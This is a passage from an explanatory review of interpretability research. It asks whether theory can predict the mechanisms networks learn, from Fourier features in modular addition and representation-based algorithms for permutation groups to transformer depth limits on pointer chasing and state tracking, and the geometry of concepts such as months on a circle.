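Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, offer a reason to expect it. For each pair of inputs, they subtract the highest score of any wrong answer from the score of the correct answer. The network's margin is the smallest of these gaps over all pairs. Larger weights would increase every gap, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the network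 with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible value.

Morwani and colleagues then worked out which networks have that margin. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, a neuron's contribution is proportional to

Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in the neuron's first set of weights, and v̂ and ŵ are the same for the other two. Each term multiplies three strengths together, so spreading a fixed total over several frequencies is wasteful. A neuron that splits its weight evenly between two frequencies contributes only 71% as much as one that uses a single frequency. But the network as a whole should use every frequency, because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. As in the last row of the table, using every frequency equally gives all wrong answers the same low score.

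With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and one particular measure of weight size, the largest margin is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

This explanation came after the fact, as the paper acknowledges. But the paper also made new claims, including the exact margin and the use of every frequency, and networks trained with the matching penalty behaved as the theorem implied. The fit was looser with ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty, where a typical neuron had only about 90% of its strength in one frequency. The theorem explains why a frequency-based solution is attractive, but it gets the number of frequencies wrong for the original transformer that prompted it, which used only five. The theorem didn't cover that transformer's architecture.

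The theorem also concerns the best possible network, which training might not reach. Kunin and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a theory of two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first each neuron has almost no effect on the output and slowly turns towards the feature that would most reduce the remaining error. One neuron then grows quickly, the loss drops, and the process repeats among the other neurons with the error that is left. This explains why Fourier features appear in steps when a network learns modular addition.

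Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the theory to longer sums and derived two predictions that go beyond the 2023 observations. The first is that the network learns frequencies in an order set by how strongly each one appears in the numerical code for the inputs. The experimenter can choose that code, and the team's networks learned the frequencies in the predicted order. The second concerns size. To add n numbers in one step, their construction needs

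(n + 1) · 2ⁿ⁻¹ · ⌊p/2⌋

neurons, where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down. Modulo 7, that means 18 neurons for two numbers and 288 for five. The team ran 2,205 training runs with different moduli, widths and sequence lengths, and the width needed for near-perfect learning grew much as the formula implies. Some narrower networks still did well with partial solutions.

However, in the usual code each number has its own input, and all frequencies are equally strong. The theory therefore gives no order for them and could not have predicted which five frequencies the 2023 transformer would use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the particular frequencies that emerge to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which the random starting weights give some features an early advantage.

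### A forecast for every group

Addition modulo p is a group, a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the same set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, called S₅. Order matters here, since swapping the first two cards and then reversing the pack gives a different result from reversing it first. The shuffles don't lie on a circle, so the trigonometric algorithm doesn't directly apply.

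*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm for any finite group. The algorithm uses representations of the group. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a, so that multiplying two matrices matches doing the two operations in succession. For example, S₅ is the group of all shuffles of five objects. Its sign representation assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, while its standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Both are irreducible, meaning they don't break down into smaller representations.

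In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). For each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries:

score of c = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

This sum is largest when c is the correct answer, because undoing c then puts every card back where it started. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

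This is the closest that work on arithmetic comes to a theory-first prediction. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw the connection between representation theory and S₅, and a conversation with them started the project. Marks also contributed the core idea of the algorithm. The mathematics therefore seems to have come before the detailed analysis of the networks, though the paper gives no timeline. The prediction was also partly extrapolated from modular addition, where Nanda had already found the algorithm.

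The evidence for the predicted algorithm looked strong. In a network trained on S₅, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices. When the team removed the components for the standard ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. When they replaced neurons' values with the entries of the predicted matrices, the loss fell by 70%. They found similar structure across seven groups, in both transformers and networks with one hidden layer.

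The team's guesses about which representations would appear were less accurate. For S₅, they expected networks to learn representations with matrices no larger than 4 × 4, and expected the choice between the two of that size to be arbitrary. Over 50 training runs, the networks often learned larger ones, and they learned the standard representation clearly more often than the other 4 × 4 representation, which is standard multiplied by sign. The number of representations also varied between runs. The theory predicted which components were possible, but not which ones a particular network would use.

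### Cosets and representations

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. It found that most neurons sorted shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized sets of shuffles that share some property, such as where they move card 1.

Suppose a neuron tests whether two shuffles together move card 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to position 5. Card 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when those two positions match. The neuron gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle, and the same values with opposite signs for the second, so the two values add up to zero if the positions match. A positive sum activates the neuron and is evidence that card 1 does not end up in position 5. The ReLU outputs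 zero for negative sums, so other neurons have to detect those. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each combination of card and position, are enough to identify any shuffle.

In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, Stander and colleagues found that the great majority of neurons had almost exactly one value per coset. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the 1s and −1s of the sign representation. In their explanation, only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, so replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which leaves the hidden sums unchanged, should not hurt performance. When they tried this, the loss fell, which the matrix algorithm does not predict.

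Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two accounts describe different aspects of the same neurons. The standard matrices for S₅ move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space the way shuffles move five cards. A neuron that measures the position of one of these points along a fixed direction computes a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. It also has the same value for every shuffle that moves the point to the same place, so it sorts shuffles into cosets.

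This account explains the preference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points. The standard representation can use five points, so it needs 25 neurons, while the other 4 × 4 representation needs at least ten points, and so at least 100 neurons. Ranking all of S₅'s representations by the fewest points each needs gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. Wu and colleagues already knew the second ranking, but they didn't have to adjust their account to fit it. Marchetti and colleagues' formula gives both 4 × 4 representations the same score under the usual code, though it assumes a different kind of neuron. Their theory does imply that networks prefer representations with smaller matrices, slightly for pairs and more strongly for longer sequences.

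Wu and colleagues tested how much they understood by turning each explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and verifies its answers with much less calculation than checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If that difference is too small to change an answer, the real network must also be right.

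Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair of inputs. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. The coset explanation on its own guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues warn that the way they turned it into a proof might have been too pessimistic.

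They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset explanation was wrong, and got results in the same direction. So a false explanation can pass an intervention test if the test doesn't distinguish it from competing explanations.

The forecast that networks would use irreducible representations has held up and now has more theoretical support. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that an idealised form of training almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. Morwani and colleagues had shown that margin maximisation favours this too, although their theorem for S₅ has the network using every representation except the trivial one, whereas the networks of Chughtai and colleagues usually learned two. The 2023 forecast missed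 how the neurons do the multiplication, a step that Chughtai and colleagues had treated largely as a black box and that the two research groups disagreed about.

### One algorithm or several?

Even modular addition has more than one solution. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm described above the "clock" and found that some networks used another, which they called the "pizza". In the pizza, the network adds the two points on the circle as vectors instead of multiplying sines and cosines. If the points are at angles α and β, their sum has length 2|cos((α − β)/2)| and lies along the line halfway between them. Doubling that line's angle gives α + β. Two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle almost cancel and leave a very short vector, so the network needs other frequencies to handle those pairs.

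Which algorithm appeared depended on training settings unrelated to addition. A theorist who knew only the task could have predicted circles and frequencies, but not whether a network would learn the clock or pizza algorithm. Networks with one hidden layer also tend to use all the frequencies, while one-layer transformers tend to use far fewer, according to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

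In that paper, McCracken and colleagues argue that these networks nevertheless share one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, remainders from suitable divisors can identify a number. For example, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows down the answer, and only the correct answer fits all of them. Clock and pizza networks can both do this, although they compute each frequency's contribution differently. Because this description omits such details, it covers more networks but is also harder to refute.

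Fourier structure is common. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in recurrent networks that add modulo p, as we would expect from the group theory. The theory helps less with other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no known formula of this kind. Marchetti and colleagues point out that groups contain only reversible operations, so their theory does not yet cover tasks with an irreversible step such as "reset to zero".

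### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, alongside everything else, and ordinary sums don't wrap around, but several groups have still found Fourier features in these models. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that some mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a line that tracks size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Interventions suggested that the models use the helix to add, and Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that they do so with a version of the clock algorithm.

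Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2024. They found neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as an input within a certain range or an answer with a particular remainder, and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. They argued that the models solve sums with many such heuristics instead of one general algorithm.

The theorems about toy networks don't settle this. The idea of looking for circles came partly from modular addition, so finding them is a successful extrapolation. But the periods of 10 and 100 presumably reflect decimal notation, and group theory alone would not single them out. Marchetti and colleagues' rule about the strength of each frequency in the input code might help explain them, but it assumes a fixed code and a two-layer network, while a language model learns its own code and has many layers. *Fourier Circuits in Neural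 Networks and Transformers* (2024), which studies modular addition with several inputs, acknowledges that how transformers and language models do even this task is still difficult to explain in theory.

The two accounts of language models may also overlap, as the matrix and coset accounts did. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a simple pattern, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it could be part of a circular representation. To help distinguish the accounts, researchers could take a model's representation of the first number in a sum and rotate its period-10 circle by a tenth of a turn. If the model uses the clock algorithm, the last digit of its answer should go up by one for every pair of numbers, with 9 becoming 0. If it relies on many separate patterns, the rotation should have this effect for only some pairs.

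## Can the limits of an architecture reveal which algorithm it uses?

Some arguments about a network's mechanism start from its architecture rather than from the task, as theories of arithmetic do. In one pass from input to output, a transformer can perform only as many rounds of attention as it has layers. If an algorithm needs a hundred steps, each depending on the last, a twelve-layer transformer can't run it step by step in a single pass. If the network still solves the task in one pass, it must be using another method, and a theorist who can list the alternatives has a prediction about the mechanism.

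### Following a chain

In the sequence baebcabebdea, the last letter is "a", and the previous "a", in sixth place, has a "b" after it. Finding that "b" is the induction task. A second hop goes from this "b" to the one before it, in fourth place, which has a "c" after it, so the answer after two hops is "c".

Following eight such pointers one at a time takes eight steps. But suppose every position already stores p₁(i), the position that its own first hop leads to. In the next layer, each position can look up the position it points to and copy the pointer stored there. Because all positions do this at once, the reach of every pointer doubles with each layer:

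p₂(i) = p₁(p₁(i)), p₄(i) = p₂(p₂(i)), p₈(i) = p₄(p₄(i))

Repeated doubling covers eight hops in three steps. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer with one head per layer can follow k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, without becoming wider as k grows. It can therefore follow eight hops in five layers, using two to find the first hop and three to double the number of hops covered. They also showed that, for long chains in narrow networks, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k. This lower bound depends on an unproven conjecture about how many rounds of communication parallel computers need to distinguish one large ring from two rings half its size.

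They then trained small transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens, mixing tasks of up to 16 hops. The two-layer network could solve tasks of one hop, the three-layer network two, and each further layer doubled the number, up to 16 hops with six layers. Attention patterns in the six-layer network resembled the construction in the proof. A head in the first layer attended to the preceding letter, one in the second layer found the first hop, and later heads found positions further along the chain.

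This is a specific prediction that could have failed, although the proof and the experiments appeared together and the evidence for the mechanism comes from attention patterns. The theorem allows three hops in three layers, but the trained network's error rose quickly beyond two, perhaps because it had to learn every number of hops at once. Networks with too few layers also did better than expected if doubling were their only option. Sanford and colleagues suggest that these networks could memorise much of the input, because their width of 128 exceeded the length of the sequence. The alphabet also had only four letters, so the networks rarely had to look far back.

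Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit that does not depend on any unproven conjecture. For a one-layer transformer to solve the induction task on every sequence of length n, the product of its number of heads, its width and its bits per number must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, while the bits per number grow only with log n.

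In the proof, Alice knows the letters that might be the answer, and Bob knows which one the last position should retrieve. A head outputs a weighted average, so Alice can summarise her letters for Bob by sending only their average and total weight, however many letters there are. If a few small heads could solve the task, Bob could recover any letter from a message too short to contain them all, which is impossible. The argument doesn't work with a second layer, because the first layer can give each letter a record of the one before it.

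Researchers had already found induction heads in trained models, so the theorem explains them after the fact. For a layer with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer transformer succeeding on texts of a few thousand tokens. But in 2023 Bietti and colleagues found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on a version of the task, while two-layer ones could learn it.

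### Forecasts from a programming language

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) had earlier tried to predict a network's layout from a program written in their language RASP, which allows only operations that a transformer can perform. A "select" operation marks which positions each position should read from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values there. Together they describe an attention head. All other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does.

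To reverse a word of n letters, for example, a program must fill each position i (counting from zero) with the letter at position n − 1 − i. It must first compute n, which it can do by averaging a list that has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The average is 1/n. Finding the right letter depends on this result, so the program needs two layers with one head each.

Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the sizes the programs required. On seven of the tasks, the best of four networks was more than 99.5% accurate. They also trained smaller networks on most tasks. The table gives average accuracy, and the networks in its last column were also twice as wide.

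| Task | Layers forecast | Forecast size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 2 | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Count the distinct tokens that are equally frequent | 2 | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
| Sort the tokens | 2 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| List tokens by frequency | 3 | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| Check one kind of bracket | 2 | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
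| Check two kinds of bracket | 3 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% |

The predicted size was nearly always enough, but only some tasks clearly needed it. A single layer was enough for sorting. It spread its attention fairly evenly over the input, and the network seemed to count how often each token occurred and use the counts to work out which token belonged in each position. This method works when there are few possible tokens, whereas the RASP program could handle any number.

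The programs were worse predictors of attention patterns. The patterns matched when the task was to count how often each token occurs in an input that begins with a special marker. They matched partly for reversing, where the second layer did what the program required but the first seemed to find the length in another way. They didn't match in the other six tasks. When the team also trained networks to copy the program's attention in three of the harder tasks, the networks learned to do so and were over 99% accurate. This shows that the networks could run those programs, though ordinary training usually didn't produce them.

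A program or construction shows only that a certain size is enough, and someone may find a smaller one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a two-layer solution to a general form of the induction task for which the known construction had three layers. Training also may not find a program, even a short one. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) makes this point, but notes evidence that transformers perform better on unfamiliar input lengths when the task has a short RASP program. Researchers avoid this problem when they compile RASP programs into transformers to test interpretability methods on known mechanisms, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

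### Shortcuts through a sequence of changes

An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one state to another with each input. A recurrent network can simulate it by updating the state once per input, but a transformer usually has far fewer layers than inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can still simulate any automaton for T inputs with a number of layers proportional to log T. The transformer combines the effects of pairs of neighbouring inputs, then of groups of four, then eight, and applies the combined effect to the starting state only at the end.

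A fixed number of layers is enough to simulate some automata, however long the input. For example, to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, an attention head can average the inputs, and the MLP can convert the average into a count and check whether it is odd. A similar solution exists for every "solvable" automaton, which roughly means one built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. An automaton that tracks the order of five cards through arbitrary shuffles can't be built from these parts. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as computer scientists conjecture, then no fixed-depth transformer whose width grows at most polynomially with input length, and whose precision grows at most logarithmically, can simulate this automaton at every length.

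Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, including shuffles of five objects. This is consistent with the theorem, since seven rounds of pairing are enough to cover 100 inputs. The team interpreted only a few simple networks and didn't claim that the others matched the constructions in their proofs. In a network that tracked a walker between two walls, they found attention heads that located the most recent contact with each wall, as in their construction.

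If the network determines whether the number of 1s is odd by first counting them, it may fail on counts it rarely saw in training. Its accuracy did fall on such counts, while a recurrent network's did not. This is indirect evidence about the mechanism, but theory suggested where to look for the failure.

### Signatures of four algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) took the argument further in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* by working out what each candidate algorithm should look like inside a model. They trained language models to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

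Their intervention uses two sequences that differ only in the first shuffle. While the model processes the second sequence, they replace its activations at one layer, at every position up to some point, with those from the first sequence. They then check whether the model gives the first sequence's answer. They also train probes to read the current order of the objects and the parity of that order, which is whether an odd or even number of swaps would produce it.

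| Algorithm | Positions to replace to switch the final answer | What a probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: apply one shuffle per layer | One more with each layer | The order at one more position with each layer |
| Parallel: combine all shuffles in a fixed number of layers | Only the first few until a certain layer, then all of them | The order at every position from that layer on |
| Associative: combine pairs, then groups of four, eight and so on | Twice as many with each layer | The order at twice as many positions with each layer |
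| Parity-associative: find the parity first, then the rest by grouping | As for associative if the two answers have the same parity, otherwise all of them after the early layers | Parity everywhere from an early layer, and the order as for associative |

The limits of the architecture exclude some of these algorithms. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so it can't process 100 shuffles by applying one per layer. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as conjectured, no parallel method works at every length for five objects. Such a method does exist for three objects.

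The models showed the associative signature in some runs and the parity-associative signature in others, even when the runs differed only in the order of the training data. Probes and interventions always agreed on which signature a model had. In the parity-associative models, some early heads attended to the shuffles with odd parity, and replacing only part of the sequence in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm, even where a transformer could have used it.

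The limits on what a transformer can express do not predict which of the two algorithms it learns. Models built like GPT-2 were about evenly split between them. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text, and the parity-associative algorithm if they had not. First training a model to report only the parity led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

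The associative algorithm is a good example of theory coming first. It resembles the 2022 construction of Liu and colleagues, it appeared in models of several sizes and types, and the evidence for it includes interventions. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the other algorithm, so a theorist working only from the literature would have missed it. They probably added it to their list after examining some models. They also caution that a model could show an algorithm's signature without using exactly that algorithm. Both kinds of model became much less accurate on sequences not much longer than those in training, so neither had learned a method that works at every length.

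### When the assumptions fail

An impossibility proof holds only under its assumptions, and small changes to them can matter. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by the kinds of change they involve, using variables in a computer program as examples. In the easiest tasks, the program sets each variable once. At the second level, it can overwrite a variable with a new value, and at the third, it can calculate the new value from the old one, as in x = x + 5. In the hardest tasks, a variable can also take its value from another, as when two variables swap values.

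In one standard model of a transformer, every number has a fixed number of bits, and the transformer can do only the easiest level of tasks at every text length. More precision inside the attention calculation makes some second-level tasks possible. In another model, precision grows with the length of the text, and the transformer can do every task up to the third level. Anyone who claims that transformers cannot do a task therefore needs to specify which model they are assuming.

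The 2026 paper also revisits an earlier theorem that a certain type of recurrent network cannot tell odd counts from even ones. The theorem assumed exact arithmetic, and the paper constructs a network of this type that succeeds because its numbers are rounded. In experiments, trained networks of this type also did well on third-level tasks. Using the theorem to rule out such a mechanism in a real network would therefore have been a mistake.

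Networks can get round the limits in other ways too. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that a family of tasks requires a minimum depth, unless the network is wide enough or receives a very large number of blank tokens to use as working space. Sanford and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer can follow k hops by writing out intermediate results, using about k tokens. Depth therefore limits what a model can do in one pass much more than what it can do while writing a long answer.

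Networks can also learn an approximate solution, which a proof about exact solutions does not rule out. In the RASP experiments, networks with one layer fewer than predicted still checked brackets with 94 to 99% accuracy.

The 2026 paper on state tracking also tested pretrained models. Openly available models did well on the easiest tasks, did worse on the second level and failed completely on the hardest. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the first two levels well, but their accuracy on the other two fell sharply as sequences became longer. These failures show that the models aren't using a correct method that works at every length, but not which method they do use. A limit on expressivity need not be the cause, since transformers trained directly on the easiest tasks also failed on longer sequences, even though suitable weights exist.

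*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) derives a more specific prediction from the same theory, that models combining attention with recurrent layers should have an advantage over pure transformers at tokens whose prediction depends on a series of ordered changes. This prediction also concerns how well models predict and does not specify the mechanism. Li and colleagues looked inside their models, but only on shuffles, and did not establish whether language models use the same algorithms to follow events described in ordinary text.

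## Can the structure of the data predict how concepts are arranged?

Several theorists have tried to use statistical patterns in the training data to explain why, for example, a language model should represent March close to April. The limits of an architecture rule out some algorithms but don't explain such arrangements. To derive them from the data, theorists need a network whose learning they can calculate and a description of the data simple enough to use in the calculation.

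### Broad categories first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved one of the simplest cases. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another, with no nonlinear function in between:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

A single table could compute anything that two can, but the second layer changes how the network learns, because the best adjustment to each table depends on the current values in the other.

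The input x identifies an item, and the network learns to predict the item's properties. For example, the items might be a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits this information into separate patterns and gives each a strength, its singular value s. The strongest pattern here is what all four items share. The next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate canary from salmon and oak from rose.

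If the weights start out small, each pattern grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A pattern that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its final strength after a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate. For a network with a single table, the time is τ ln(s/ε). The table gives both times for the four items, with ε = 0.01.

| Pattern | Singular value | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
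|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary or salmon, oak or rose | 1.00 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

The two-layer network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, because broad distinctions account for more of the data. The one-layer network learns everything at about the same time.

The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. When the two-layer network has learned the first two patterns but not the third, which separates the canary from the salmon, it treats the two animals alike. Since only the canary flies, the network gives the salmon a score of 0.5 for flying. The score returns to zero once the network learns the third pattern. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's belief that worms have bones, and prove that one-layer networks never make such mistakes.

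This order had already appeared in simulations of more realistic networks, which learned to separate animals from plants before birds from fish. The derivation added exact learning curves and the conditions under which they hold. One condition is that the weights start small. Networks that started with large weights learned the same answers, but the similarities between their internal representations of the items differed from one network to the next.

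Saxe and colleagues also analysed items that form a ring, where neighbours share more properties than distant items do. The patterns are then waves around the ring, and the network learns the slowest-varying waves first. The two slowest-varying waves together place the items on a circle. The calculation used artificial data, and the paper did not apply it to words.

### Why months should lie on a circle

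Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days and months in circles before anyone had derived such circles from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) were explaining a known fact in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, but they derived the circles from word counts, without using the models' activations.

They began with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. The score

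Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

is positive if the two words appear together more often than they would by chance. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that word2vec roughly chooses its vectors so that multiplying any two of them entry by entry, and adding up the results, gives their score. Anyone who has the scores can therefore calculate the vectors without training a model.

The score for a pair of months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. March and May, for example, have about the same score as September and November. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount barely changes the score.

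A small case shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for two neighbouring seasons, and 0 for opposite ones. Three coordinates are enough to reproduce these scores:

| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Summer | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Autumn | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Winter | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The first coordinate is the same for every season. The other two put the seasons in order on a circle, and any other three-coordinate solution is a rotation or mirror image of this one.

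With more points around the year, the coordinates are again waves. The first pair completes one cycle a year, the next pair two, and so on. In Wikipedia, the scores fall roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and for many evenly spaced dates the size of the nth wave is then proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is the interval, in half-years, over which the association falls to 37% of its value. If that takes three months, the second wave is 56% as large as the first. The two largest coordinates therefore show a circle, and adding a third bends it into a saddle.

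The same reasoning predicts different shapes for other concepts. Years don't repeat, so they should lie on an open curve, and plotting any two of the curve's main coordinates should give a particular looping figure. For American states, the main coordinates should change gradually across the map. The theory explains why a linear probe can recover a year or a location from only a few coordinates, and predicts how fast the probe's error falls as it uses more coordinates.

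Karkada and colleagues calculated word vectors from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles. They estimated σ from the word scores rather than adjusting it to fit the vectors. The vectors for months, for all 365 dates and for years closely followed the predicted curves. In the small language model Gemma 2 2B, months, years and states were also arranged largely as predicted. The evidence for that model consists mostly of plots that look alike, and the team tested no larger language model.

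Several of the mismatches have clear causes. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves back towards the circle from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. A theory with one fixed vector per word can't explain this movement. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has a great many articles about them. Gemma also processes years digit by digit, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as more alike than the theory implies. The theory gets the relative sizes of the waves about right, but it usually gets their absolute size wrong.

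The team then altered the data by setting the score between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. The months still formed a circle in vectors of 1,000 dimensions. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their scores with the months contain enough information to restore the order. When the only other words were numbers from "one" to "seventeen", the order disappeared.

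This experiment supports the claim that the circle comes from the statistics of the whole vocabulary. It doesn't show that a language model uses the circle, and the interventions by Engels and colleagues are still the better evidence for that. The theory is weakest where it extends from word2vec to transformers. Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word embeddings. They observed that Gemma agrees with the theory, but they can't yet derive this agreement.

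### Right angles in a hierarchy

In 2024 Kiho Park and colleagues predicted how language models represent a category and its subcategories, such as animals and birds. They assumed that models represent concepts as directions, and that moving along a direction should change one concept and leave unrelated ones alone. Turning a bird into a fish, for example, should not affect whether it is an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore be the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector for what distinguishes birds from other animals.

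To test this, they subtracted the parent concept's vector from the child's and measured the angle between the difference and the parent. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones. In Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, the angles are close to 90 degrees, and they are clearly different when each child is paired with the wrong parent. That comparison is fairly easy to pass, though. If a child and its parent have nothing in common and their vectors are equally long, the angle is 135 degrees, so any vectors in which the child shares enough with its parent will give an angle closer to 90.

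Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, object that the right angles can be explained without considering how the model uses them. They calculated vectors from a simple assumption about text, that the score M for two words falls by about 71% with each step between them in the hierarchy. The calculation involved no language model and no noise, yet its vectors passed the same test, with angles close to but not exactly 90 degrees.

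Right angles between concept vectors can follow from symmetry alone. Suppose the vectors for "bird" and "fish" are equally long, and the vector for "animal" is their average. The difference between "bird" and "animal" is then at right angles to "animal", whatever the angle between "bird" and "fish". This example is simplified, and the concept vectors in the real test come from a more complicated estimate.

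Nava and Wyart also derived how the differences between word vectors should be ordered by size, which Park and colleagues had not predicted. If the two branches below a word are interchangeable, the direction along which the vectors differ most, apart from one related to depth in the hierarchy, should separate the broadest categories. Among organisms, this direction separates plants from animals. Directions along which the vectors differ less separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues had found that networks learn such distinctions in the same order, from broad to fine.

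The tests used hierarchies of 15 words, with up to 5,000 hierarchies sampled for each starting word. The main directions matched the theory much better than they did after the words were shuffled, both in word embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. The tests excluded candidate words with several meanings and did not cover activations in the model's middle layers.

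The near-right angles are real, but they don't favour the explanation that led Park and colleagues to predict them. Their account could still be correct about what the directions do, but measuring angles can't test that. Researchers would have to steer a model from "bird" to "fish" and check whether the probability of "animal" stays the same.

### Images made of patches

Image generators allow a stricter test, because a theory can try to predict each picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images, then generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. If it learned this task perfectly from a finite set of images, it could only reproduce them. Each step would move the picture towards the training images it most resembled, until it matched one of them.

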